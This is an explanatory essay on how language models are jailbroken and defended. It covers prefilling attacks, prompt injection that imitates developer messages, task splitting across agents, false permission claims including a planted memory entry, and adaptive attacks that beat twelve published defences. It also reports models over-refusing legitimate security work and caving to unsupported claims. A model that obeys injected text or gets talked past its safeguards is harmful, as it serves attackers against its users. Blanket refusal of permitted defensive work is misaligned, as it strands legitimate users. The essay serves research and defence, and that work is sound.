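Later researchers have found other ways to make models refuse even after an unsafe answer has begun. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains the model in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, this method suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training, averaged over three models. It also improved resistance to prefilling. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state still registers harm deep into a harmful answer. The signal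 is hard to read from the answer's own tokens but becomes clear if the developer inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. If so, the model already has much of the information it needs to stop, but ordinary safety training hasn't taught it to use that information to refuse.

At least one recent model still has this weakness. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report a test by the research organisation FAR.AI in which the Chinese model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers began its answer with one fixed piece of text. Some of its competitors are much harder to break. Earlier, in July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it ran, though safeguards outside the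 model weights may have contributed.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Prefilling works partly because a language model receives its own earlier words in the same form as text from any other source. The system prompt, the user's request, a web page and the half-finished answer all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers add markers to show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and how much they influence the model depends on its training.

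David C's contrast with SQL injection depends on this point. The database software itself enforces a parameterised query, so the protection also works on inputs nobody has seen before. A language model has to learn from examples to tell instructions from data, and that learned distinction can fail on unfamiliar inputs, just as its refusals can.

David C accepts that marking and training can make attacks harder. But he prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy" rather than treat prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection. In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so he thinks developers should try to limit the likelihood and impact of attacks.

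He also warns about timing. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of break-ins and data leaks before better defaults made the attack rare. Developers are now building language models into most kinds of software, and this time they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt afterwards.

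Even without this boundary, a model need not obey everything it reads. A secretary reads the manager's instructions and the mail in the same way, but seldom pays a stranger because a letter says to. A model might learn to be just as reliable, but the developer would have to establish that by testing, and tests can miss the inputs on which the model fails. A guarantee therefore has to come from other software that limits what the model can do.

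### Teaching the policy as well as the examples

If models fail on unfamiliar inputs because they have learned from examples, they might do better by reasoning from a rule. OpenAI took this approach with o1, one of the first models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many failures of earlier safety training to two features of that training. Developers used their written policies only to label answers as good or bad, so the model had to infer the policy from the labels. The model also had to answer difficult cases without reasoning through them first.

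OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gave the model requests with the relevant parts of the safety policy, and collected answers in which the reasoning referred to that policy. It then deleted the policy text from the prompts and trained the model on what remained, so the model learned to recall and apply the policy without seeing it. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which a second model with access to the policy scored the answers.

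In OpenAI's main example, a user writes in ROT13 to ask how to take payments without the police tracing him. The model decodes the message in its reasoning, identifies the attempted trick, checks the policy and refuses. The ability to read encoded text, which made GPT-4 less safe than GPT-3.5 in the Base64 test, helps the model refuse here. OpenAI reported that the method generalised well beyond the training data, and that o1 improved the trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and avoiding refusals of harmless requests. The method still relies on training data, but that data also teaches the model how to decide whether to refuse.

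In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. They did not train o1-preview or o1-mini against the attacks in the study, and changed only how long the models reasoned.

Many of the researchers' tasks had one clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve a sum and ignore a marked block of text in which the attacker tried to make it give a different number. This directly tests whether a model can learn the boundary between instructions and data. For a given strength of attack, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although in some cases it rose at first. The same happened in most settings when the researchers hid instructions in web pages that the model had to read.

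In one experiment, 40 people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, between 15 and 17 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the work, which helps against people but is a small obstacle for an automated attacker.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker could sometimes get o1-mini to reason less, which made other attacks more likely to work. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

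### Later tests of longer reasoning

Results since then have been mixed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a test in which the model has to piece together a harmful aim spread over a long input. Reasoning should help here, since a model cannot refuse an aim it has not identified. With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high, but about a fifth of responses were still unsafe at the highest setting.

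*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports the opposite effect. As reasoning increased from zero to 4,096 tokens, its measure of alignment failures rose from 7.3% to 16.6% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and from 3.1% to 5.4% for the larger Qwen3-14B. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.6 also got worse.

The content of the model's reasoning may explain part of the disagreement. *RAPO* (2026), which presents a training method for safer reasoning, also reports the share of a model's reasoning that concerned safety. That share was significantly higher when the model refused an attack than when the attack worked, and it fell as the attacks became more complex. A model that uses its extra tokens to solve the puzzle in a jailbreak could easily become more helpful to the attacker.

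*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input are close to the model's training data, and that models that are already fairly robust gain the most. If this is right, reasoning extends what a model has learned from examples but cannot replace it, so a developer would want both.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 can also become more robust when they reason for longer. But when attackers could access the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, presumably because a longer chain has more places where something harmful can appear. A company can hide the reasoning on its own website, but not from someone who runs the model on their own computer.

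Smaller models often learn to reason about safety by copying a stronger one, which may work less well than OpenAI's original method. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six ordinary chat models on the safety reasoning of seven reasoning models. When they drew eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had first received an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. An attacker may therefore succeed just by sending the same request again.

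Pathmanathan and Huang traced the unsafe answers to behaviour from earlier training that remained after the models learned to reason about safety. Using the same kind of divergence as Qi and colleagues, they found that these answers stayed closer than the safe ones to the original model's predictions. They then had the system choose, from every eight answers, the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. Across three benchmarks, this cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35%, but it also lowered the models' performance by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge.

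Longer reasoning helped least with requests that a safety policy does not clearly cover. When Zaremba and colleagues let an attacking program reword harmful requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. It often began by removing any sign of bad intent, after which answering might no longer break the policy. In a related test, the researchers put the requests in the past tense, so a question about how to plagiarise academic work became one about how people had done so. The model gave a general account, which the automatic grader marked as a failure, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it. They say that a model can apply a policy to a new case only if the policy exists, sets out what is allowed and is known to the model, and that extra reasoning helps only with applying it.

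## Requests whose harm cannot be read from the text

An attacker who removes every sign of bad intent from a request may end up with one that honest people send every day. A criminal and a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, can ask about a software flaw in the same words. A model that has only those words to go on must treat both people alike, so it will either help the criminal or refuse the tester.

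### The error that remains

Suppose 10,000 people send a model the same dual-use request, and 2% of them are malicious. If the model refuses, it fails 9,800 legitimate users. If it answers, it helps 200 criminals. The developer could collect more examples of the request, each labelled with the sender's true purpose, but these would only improve the estimate of the malicious share. With $n$ examples, the standard error of that estimate is

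$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{n}},$$

or 0.44 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 0.044 for 100,000. The estimate gets closer to 2%, but 2% of the senders are still malicious.

The irreducible error is the error that remains even under the best possible rule. Let $x$ be the text of a request and $\pi(x)$ the share of its senders who are malicious. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to answer whenever $\pi(x)$ is below one half, and the irreducible error is the average over all requests of

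$$\min(\pi(x),\ 1-\pi(x)).$$

For the request above, this is 2%. In practice the two mistakes are rarely equally bad. If helping a malicious user costs $c_h$ and refusing a legitimate one costs $c_r$, the model should answer only if

$$\pi(x)\,c_h < (1-\pi(x))\,c_r.$$

If helping one criminal is 100 times as bad as refusing one honest user, the model should answer a request only when fewer than about 1% of the people sending it are malicious. At 2%, it should refuse everyone. Someone has to choose that ratio, because examples labelled with who sent each request don't contain it.

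Only new information can reduce the error. Suppose the service starts checking identities, and 70% of legitimate users pass, as do 5% of malicious users, perhaps with stolen accounts. The table shows the loss from each policy, where refusing one legitimate user counts as one unit.

| Policy | Criminals helped | Honest users refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everybody | 200 | 0 | 20,000 |
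| Refuse everybody | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Answer only those who pass the check | 10 | 2,940 | 3,940 |

The check cuts the loss under the best policy by 60%, without changing the model or its input text. An account's history could help in the same way if malicious users tend to have different histories from honest ones. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes a scheme of this kind, in which only authorised security researchers could get dual-use help.

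Ten criminals still get through in the example because an identity check shows who is asking but not why. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that calling a user's intent "verified" is therefore misleading. Software can check whether an AI agent stayed within its budget or opened only permitted files, but it can only estimate what the user is trying to achieve.

### Claims of permission

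Users can also just say that they have permission. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) points out that such a claim adds only more text, whereas conventional software relies on login sessions and cryptographic credentials that come from outside the conversation. Text can still be evidence, depending on who tends to write it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{legitimate} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{legitimate})} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{legitimate})}.$$

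If legitimate and malicious users are equally likely to claim permission, the claim doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose 2% of users are malicious, and 60% of them claim permission, compared with 10% of legitimate users. Then about 11% of the users who make the claim are malicious, so the model should treat it as a reason for more caution. If a model complies more often when users claim permission, malicious users will learn to make the claim, since doing so takes no effort.

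In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the technology company's threat research group, published an analysis of prompt logs from hackers' and fraudsters' computers. The logs came from AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time, the users told the model that they were allowed to do the work, often by claiming to own the equipment. Others called the job a capture-the-flag contest (a hacking game with purpose-built targets) or a bug bounty (a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws). One fraudster saved a statement in the model's long-term memory that all targets were approved, so that the claim applied to every later session. Talos found no sophisticated encodings or disguises in the logs.

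In some of these cases, the model had evidence against the user's claim. The operator of a bulk email system asked whether his mailing was legal, and the model described it as close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. He replied that they were his own former users. The model then reversed its answer and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". But the dataset names suggested that the addresses came from other companies, and the model explained this away with a reason the operator hadn't given. Better training might well prevent such mistakes, so they are not part of the irreducible error.

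Models sometimes asked for proof of authorisation. When an apparent novice wanted to test a company's systems, the model asked for a link to a bounty programme or a written scope of work. At times, repeating that the work was for a bug bounty was enough to overcome the objection. Another user argued at length with a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

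Even the researchers often couldn't tell who was honest. Talos writes that in bug bounty and testing work, it is hard to tell whether someone is acting for a client or has invented the client to persuade the model. Its analysts could read logs from many sessions and the tools and results stored with them, which is usually more than a model sees when it has to decide.

According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos found the logs because their owners' security mistakes had exposed them online. Such a sample will over-represent careless people, who may also use the crudest methods, so it cannot show that more careful criminals do without elaborate jailbreaks. It also cannot show how often attacks succeed, because people who met a refusal and gave up probably left less behind to find, and nobody knows how many of them there were.

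Honest users can suffer when models distrust claims of permission. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused or gave watered-down answers to 12.2% of them. The rate was 21.8% for prompts that mentioned permission or the competition, and 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from the refused prompts and retested the same set of tasks, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have caused part of the difference. They suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which would be reasonable under the Bayesian calculation above.

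### Judging the answer instead of the asker

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends basing refusals on a request's technical content, because malicious users can lie about their purpose. In the inequality above, the developer would estimate $c_h$, the harm an answer would do in the wrong hands, instead of estimating $\pi(x)$ from what users say about themselves. The text of a request is a much better guide to $c_h$ than to $\pi(x)$. A model can also lower $c_h$ by giving a partial answer, such as an explanation of a flaw without the code to exploit it.

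*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on 430 vulnerable programs. For each program, a model had to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a working exploit. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a usable weapon. The ratings appear to reflect real differences in usefulness to an attacker. An open-weight DeepSeek model built a working exploit in 26 of 27 cases when given a proof of concept rated 4, compared with 15 of 27 without one. But pairs of experts gave exactly the same rating only 52.5% of the time, and agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe (1 or 2) or risky (3 or 4) 82.4% of the time.

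Current products make little use of this distinction. Five of the seven closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refused every proof of concept and every exploit, safe or risky. They therefore refused all the risky requests, but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models hardly ever refused, and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks where the researchers could check success. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to distinguishing risky proofs of concept from safe ones, but it refused only 12.8% of the risky ones, compared with 3.8% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused safe proofs of concept more often (93.0%) than risky ones (75.8%).

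Models may still be able to learn the distinction despite these results. Provider filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so the companies may have decided that $c_h$ is very high and blocked the whole category.

Saebo and colleagues also added a sentence of unsupported context to 50 of the tasks, such as a claim that the user was a student, worked in a security team or was testing a client's system. Three of the five models hardly changed. Opus 5.5 became less helpful to honest users, complying with between 37.0% and 50.7% of safe requests, down from 53.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests, so such a claim could help an attacker.

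Blocking a whole category of requests can deny defenders help when they most need it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the material because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company ran the analysis on an open-weight model instead.

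An AI agent with access to tools can sometimes find the facts that a request leaves out. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian et al., 2026) observes that models often decide based on the address the user types. They refuse to attack a well-known website but agree to attack an address that looks like the user's own computer, although such an address can lead to somebody else's server. The paper proposes that agents inspect the target before deciding. The researchers tested eight models on realistic pages that they had inserted into real government, healthcare, power and transport websites. The models recognised what the target was and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

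Inspecting a website can show that it belongs to a hospital, but not whether the hospital hired the user to test it. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues therefore suggest that agents always refuse to attack targets in those four sectors and always accept obvious practice targets. Most security work falls between these two cases, where the decision still depends on context.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

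Judging each request by its content also fails if a user divides a harmful project into parts whose content is harmless. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, write a forbidden text $w$ as

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n),$$

where the $e_i$ are permitted pieces and $S$ is the plan for putting them together. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, consists largely of functions that ordinary programs need as well. A filter can judge each function correctly and still miss the ransomware, because a user who asks for the functions in separate conversations never shows it the other pieces or the plan. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem, and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring, instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it.

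They also say that decomposition requires the user to know the plan and which pieces to ask for. Any text can be built from single letters, for example, but a model that supplies letters gives nothing new to someone who already knows what order to put them in. Decomposition is dangerous when the pieces are hard to make and easy to assemble.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested that situation in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Their attacker wants programs with deliberate security flaws and has two models, a strong one that refuses malicious requests and a weak one that accepts them. The strong model does the difficult, legitimate part, and the weak model then makes the result harmful. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, but neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, even when the researchers let it work in steps. The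 gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% of the time with Opus.

These models are old, and GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact figures matter less than the argument. Opus received a request to write a secure program and wrote one, as it should under any sensible policy. Its developer could stop this use only by training it to refuse ordinary programming work. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt add that a developer cannot determine before release whether its model can be misused in combination with others, because each new model that somebody else publishes creates new combinations.

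Some of the people in the Cisco Talos logs spread risky tasks over several sessions and files. The most systematic example was a toolkit called Hephaestus, which divided its campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective (Mascellino, 2026, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*). Talos found that the toolkit's operators had broken into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and saw little or no sign that the models had resisted.

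### How much wording and history reveal

A defender of training data could reasonably reply that most malicious users are less careful, and that a model could learn to recognise them from their wording or follow-up questions. Suppose that in the example of 10,000 senders, training lets the model identify 80% of the malicious ones from the conversation, without mistaking any honest user for one. It can then refuse those 160 and answer everybody else. The 40 malicious senders it still helps account for a loss of 4,000 units, only slightly more than the 3,940 with the identity check. The irreducible error may therefore be large when the model sees a single sentence but small when it sees a whole conversation.

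In one case from the Talos logs, a user said he was testing how well his home network could withstand a flood of traffic, and the model wrote him a tool. He then complained that his bots weren't connecting properly, and they turned out to be nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model objected from then on, but it had already given him the basic tool.

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how conversation history affects the responses of eight models, using real questions from a website for security professionals. In one experiment with 75 questions, the user first asked for an explanation, then whether the task was feasible, then for a limited demonstration, and finally for another version of it. The models fully complied 57.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% when the user asked directly. Of the answers that changed from compliance to refusal, 54.3%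 mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 4.7% of those that stayed compliant. Splitting a task up within one conversation can therefore work against an attacker, who does better to split it across separate conversations. But compliance with harmless requests also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180, and two of the eight models became more compliant.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues preceded 50 ambiguous requests with invented turns in which the assistant appeared to have already accepted or refused the same request. The models complied 81.0% of the time after the false acceptances, 75.3% with no history and 57.8% after the false refusals. In a smaller test, even an earlier acceptance of an unrelated task led to more compliance than an earlier refusal. This history contains no new facts about the user, so the models were partly responding to things that have no bearing on intent.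 More training data could probably correct some of that.

But attackers can change what they reveal. Axios reports that some of the hackers in the Talos logs opened new sessions halfway through a task to get around restrictions. If malicious users learn which details give them away, and the share the model recognises drops from 80% to 20%, 1.6% of the remaining senders are malicious. That is above the 1% threshold, so the model should go back to refusing everybody. Identity checks are harder to get around because a convincing false identity, unlike new wording, usually costs money. However, some of the same hackers appeared to be using AI accounts stolen from companies.

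## What happens when known attacks are added to the training data

Many attacks have features that a model could learn to recognise, although training cannot teach it to tell a burglar from a locksmith who uses the same words. A request written in a cipher looks unusual, and so does a CV containing instructions for a recruiter's software. Developers therefore use adversarial training, which usually works against the attacks in the training data. Its success against other attacks depends a good deal on whether the developer uses a list of old attacks or keeps searching for new ones while the model learns.

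### A fixed list or a fresh search

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $x$ a request and $y$ the correct response. The loss $L(\theta; x, y)$ is a number that is large when the model is likely to respond wrongly. Suppose the developer knows $m$ attacks, and $T_i(x)$ is the request as attack $i$ disguises it. Training on this list means looking for the weights that achieve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta;\, T_i(x),\, y)\right],$$

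where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. A large model may soon handle all $m$ attacks. Its loss on the list is then close to zero, so further training on the list teaches it almost nothing, even if some attack outside the list works every time.

Robust optimisation replaces the list with a search:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta;\, x',\, y)\right].$$

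Here $S(x)$ is the set of changed versions of $x$ that the attacker may use. For each example, the training program searches for the version on which the current model does worst and adjusts the weights to do better on it. It then searches again, because the adjustment may have created a new weakness.

The method comes from image recognition, where an attacker can fool a model with changes too small for a person to notice. A common definition of $S(x)$ lets each colour value in the image move by at most $\varepsilon$. Consider a very simple classifier that multiplies each colour value $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker who wants a lower total moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, which reduces the total by

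$$\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value can move by about 3% of its range ($\varepsilon = 8/255$), an attacker can lower the weighted total by 0.96. Each change is invisible, but together they can reverse any decision with a margin smaller than 0.96. No such formula gives the worst case for a neural network, but a program can use gradients to find which way to move each value and get close to the worst case in a few steps.

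In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort small colour photographs into ten categories. One network, trained on photographs altered by a quick single-step attack, classified about 95% correctly under that attack but none under a stronger attack that took many steps. A network trained on a seven-step attack instead classified 46% correctly under the stronger attack and 87% correctly when the photographs were unaltered. Training on the better attack made the network much more accurate under the stronger attack, but it was still wrong more than half the time.

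Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson from a decade of such work. In image recognition, training on precomputed or weak attacks fails quickly once the attacker adapts. Only robust optimisation has produced meaningful robustness, and that robustness is limited to the kinds of change searched during training.

### No agreed set of changes for language

If a developer defined $S(x)$ by the number of changed letters, it would include adding the word "not", which can reverse an instruction, but leave out a Welsh translation, which changes every word and keeps the meaning. A definition based on meaning needs something to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. That would probably be another language model, which attackers may also be able to fool. $S(x)$ is even harder to define for prompt injections, because the attacker isn't rewording an existing text and can plant anything that fits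 in an email or on a web page.

Researchers have no agreed definition of the set for language, so a training program can search only the part that somebody thought to include.

Searching for attacks is harder in text than in images, even though text has far fewer possibilities. There are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000, while a 32 by 32 image has about $10^{3780}$ permitted versions if each colour value can take 17 positions. Text is harder because nothing lies halfway between two words, whereas moving a colour value half as far usually has about half the effect. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known gradient method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a single 20-token string. Doing this once for each of 10,000 training requests would take 2.56 billion queries, and the developer would have to repeat the search as the weights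 changed.

Developers can search for attacks more efficiently by having a language model write them. These attacks look much more like what people send, but they cover only the kinds that model tends to produce. Nasr and colleagues offer their attack programs as a test and warn developers against building defences just to beat them. A model trained until it resists one program may have learned only the patterns in that program's attacks.

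### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The study by Nasr and colleagues, released in October 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, is the broadest test of what happens when attackers adapt to a defence. The researchers thought the field had regressed. Ten years earlier, proposed defences for image classifiers at least faced attacks designed to break them. Developers of defences for language models were mostly testing them with old jailbreak prompts, or with standard attack programs that weren't adapted to the defence.

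"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences of four kinds. Some change the prompt, some train the model on attacks, some add a detector, and some rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The researchers attacked each defence with whichever method they thought most likely to work: gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or human competitors. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the programs that grade attacks are easy to fool.

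| Defence | What it does | Best automated result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can see which parts to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Every case tested |
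| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Three separate detectors | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a hidden request | 95% |

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign trained models on attacks produced with a mixture of hand-written rules and optimisation. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an assistant reads planted instructions, static attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, but an evolutionary search for attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers failed completely on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

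StruQ tested whether text planted in the data could make a model print a specific phrase instead of doing its task. Nasr and colleagues repeated that test with their reinforcement learning attacker, which always succeeded. Most of its attempts against these trained defences imitated a message from the developer. The models had apparently learned to ignore the injections in their training examples without learning that nothing in the data has the developer's authority.

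The other defences fared similarly. Static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Attackers often got round Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the malicious task as a step that the user's own task required. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model what the user wants, which doesn't help when the malicious step seems to serve the user. Attacks that evaded the detectors often looked like routine office procedure, so a detector could hardly block them without also blocking the real thing.

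The results for MELON give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps a defence. MELON runs the target model once with the user's request and once with a hidden request to summarise the same material. If the model takes the same actions both times, an instruction in the material probably caused them. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about its design. When the attacking model had that information, it wrote instructions that applied only when the target model was not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

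The human competition consisted of 40 injection challenges in AgentDojo. Competitors could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions as it ran, which is more than most attackers see. Every challenge was beaten by at least one competitor, including those on which the search program failed. Simple programs had broken image-recognition defences far more reliably than any person could, but human ingenuity still mattered a lot in attacks using language, at least when the competition took place.

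People produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. These totals don't show which defence is strongest, since they depend on how many people tried and for how long. Nasr and colleagues make clear that the percentages in the table don't show this either, because they mostly tested each defence on its original benchmark, and the benchmarks differ.

The researchers deliberately gave the attackers a large computing budget, so the study doesn't show how much more computing each defence forced an attacker to use. A defence that an attacker always beats eventually may still make the attack take ten times as much computing. The study also doesn't separate the effect of adapting to a defence from the effect of trying more often. The search could try many inputs per scenario, which may explain some of the rise in the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign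 from 2% to 96%. Real attackers can also try many times, so the 2% was misleading either way.

An earlier, smaller study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It tested eight defences, and adaptive attacks succeeded against each one more than half the time.

Nasr and colleagues think that lists of known attacks fail for a reason specific to security. In most machine learning, a model that fits its training examples too closely still does fairly well on new ones, because the new ones come from much the same source. But an attacker looks for inputs that do not resemble the training examples. They found that defences that stopped nearly every attack in public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

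This is strong evidence that training on past attacks is not enough. It provides much less evidence about robust optimisation, in which a developer keeps looking for new attacks and retraining, because Nasr and colleagues classify all three trained defences as training against existing attacks. The effects of robust optimisation are easier to see in a problem where the search for attacks is easier to define.

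### Repeated retraining in the game of Go

In the board game Go, $S(x)$ is known exactly, since the attacker can play any legal move. The winner is clear at the end of the game, and programs play far better than people do. So if repeated retraining can make any system robust, it should work for Go programs.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not a good player by ordinary standards. In its main trick, the cyclic attack, it let KataGo build a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own. The attacker then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not defend it until it was too late to save the stones. Human players could learn the trick and use it to beat superhuman programs.

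KataGo's developers responded much as a chat model's developer would, by adding positions from the cyclic attack to the training data. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the second, they trained a new attacker against the current KataGo, trained KataGo against that attacker, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

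Both kinds of adversarial training protected KataGo from the original attack. But when Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against each finished defence, the attackers won 91% of games against the version trained on hand-made positions, 81% against the version retrained for nine rounds, and 78% against the vision transformer.

Most of the reliable new attacks were also cyclic, even though KataGo had already been trained on a great many cyclic attacks. A person who understood why the first one worked would probably have recognised the later versions. KataGo seems to have learned about particular arrangements of stones instead of the general danger to a ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defences need to generalise better from each attack and that training needs a more varied set of attackers.

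The result is evidence against the idea that finding new attacks and training on them will be enough, but it isn't decisive. There were only nine rounds, and each concentrated on one line of attack. The defences also made attacks harder, since training the new attackers took more computing power than training one against the undefended program. An attacker in these experiments could play unlimited games against a copy of KataGo and consult its network, whereas someone who uses a chat website gets far fewer tries and may lose the account.

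Go is also an easier case than language, because a Go program only has to play well on a 19 by 19 board, while a language model has to handle any text a person can write. Even so, repeated retraining did not make KataGo robust.

### What size and computing power buy

Training on known attacks might work better with larger models or longer training. Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI examined this possibility in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), using open-weight models with between millions and more than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Most of the tasks were simple classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and the attacker added text to make the model give the wrong answer. These tasks have a clear right answer, so it is easy to tell whether an attack worked.

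Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. With it, larger models needed fewer attack examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example took so much more computation to process that they needed more computing power overall. A large model is therefore the better choice for a developer who is short of attack examples, and a small one for a developer who is short of computing power.

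Attackers also succeeded more often when they used more computing power, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. Their success rate rose smoothly, and there was no point at which adding more stopped helping.

Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides. Suppose the developer spends $D$ on adversarial training, and an attacker must spend $A$ to reach some chosen success rate. A simple way to describe the relationship is

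$$A = c\,D^{s},$$

where $c$ depends on the model and the attack. If $s$ is above 1, the attacker's costs grow faster than the developer's, and the developer can win by spending more. If $s$ is below 1, the attacker's costs grow more slowly. With $s = 0.5$, for instance, the developer must spend four times as much to double the attacker's costs. Across all the models in the study, the attackers had the advantage in this sense: when both sides increased their spending at the same rate, attacks succeeded more often.

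Howe and colleagues add that larger adversarially trained models might eventually reverse this, but they are extrapolating well beyond the models they tested.

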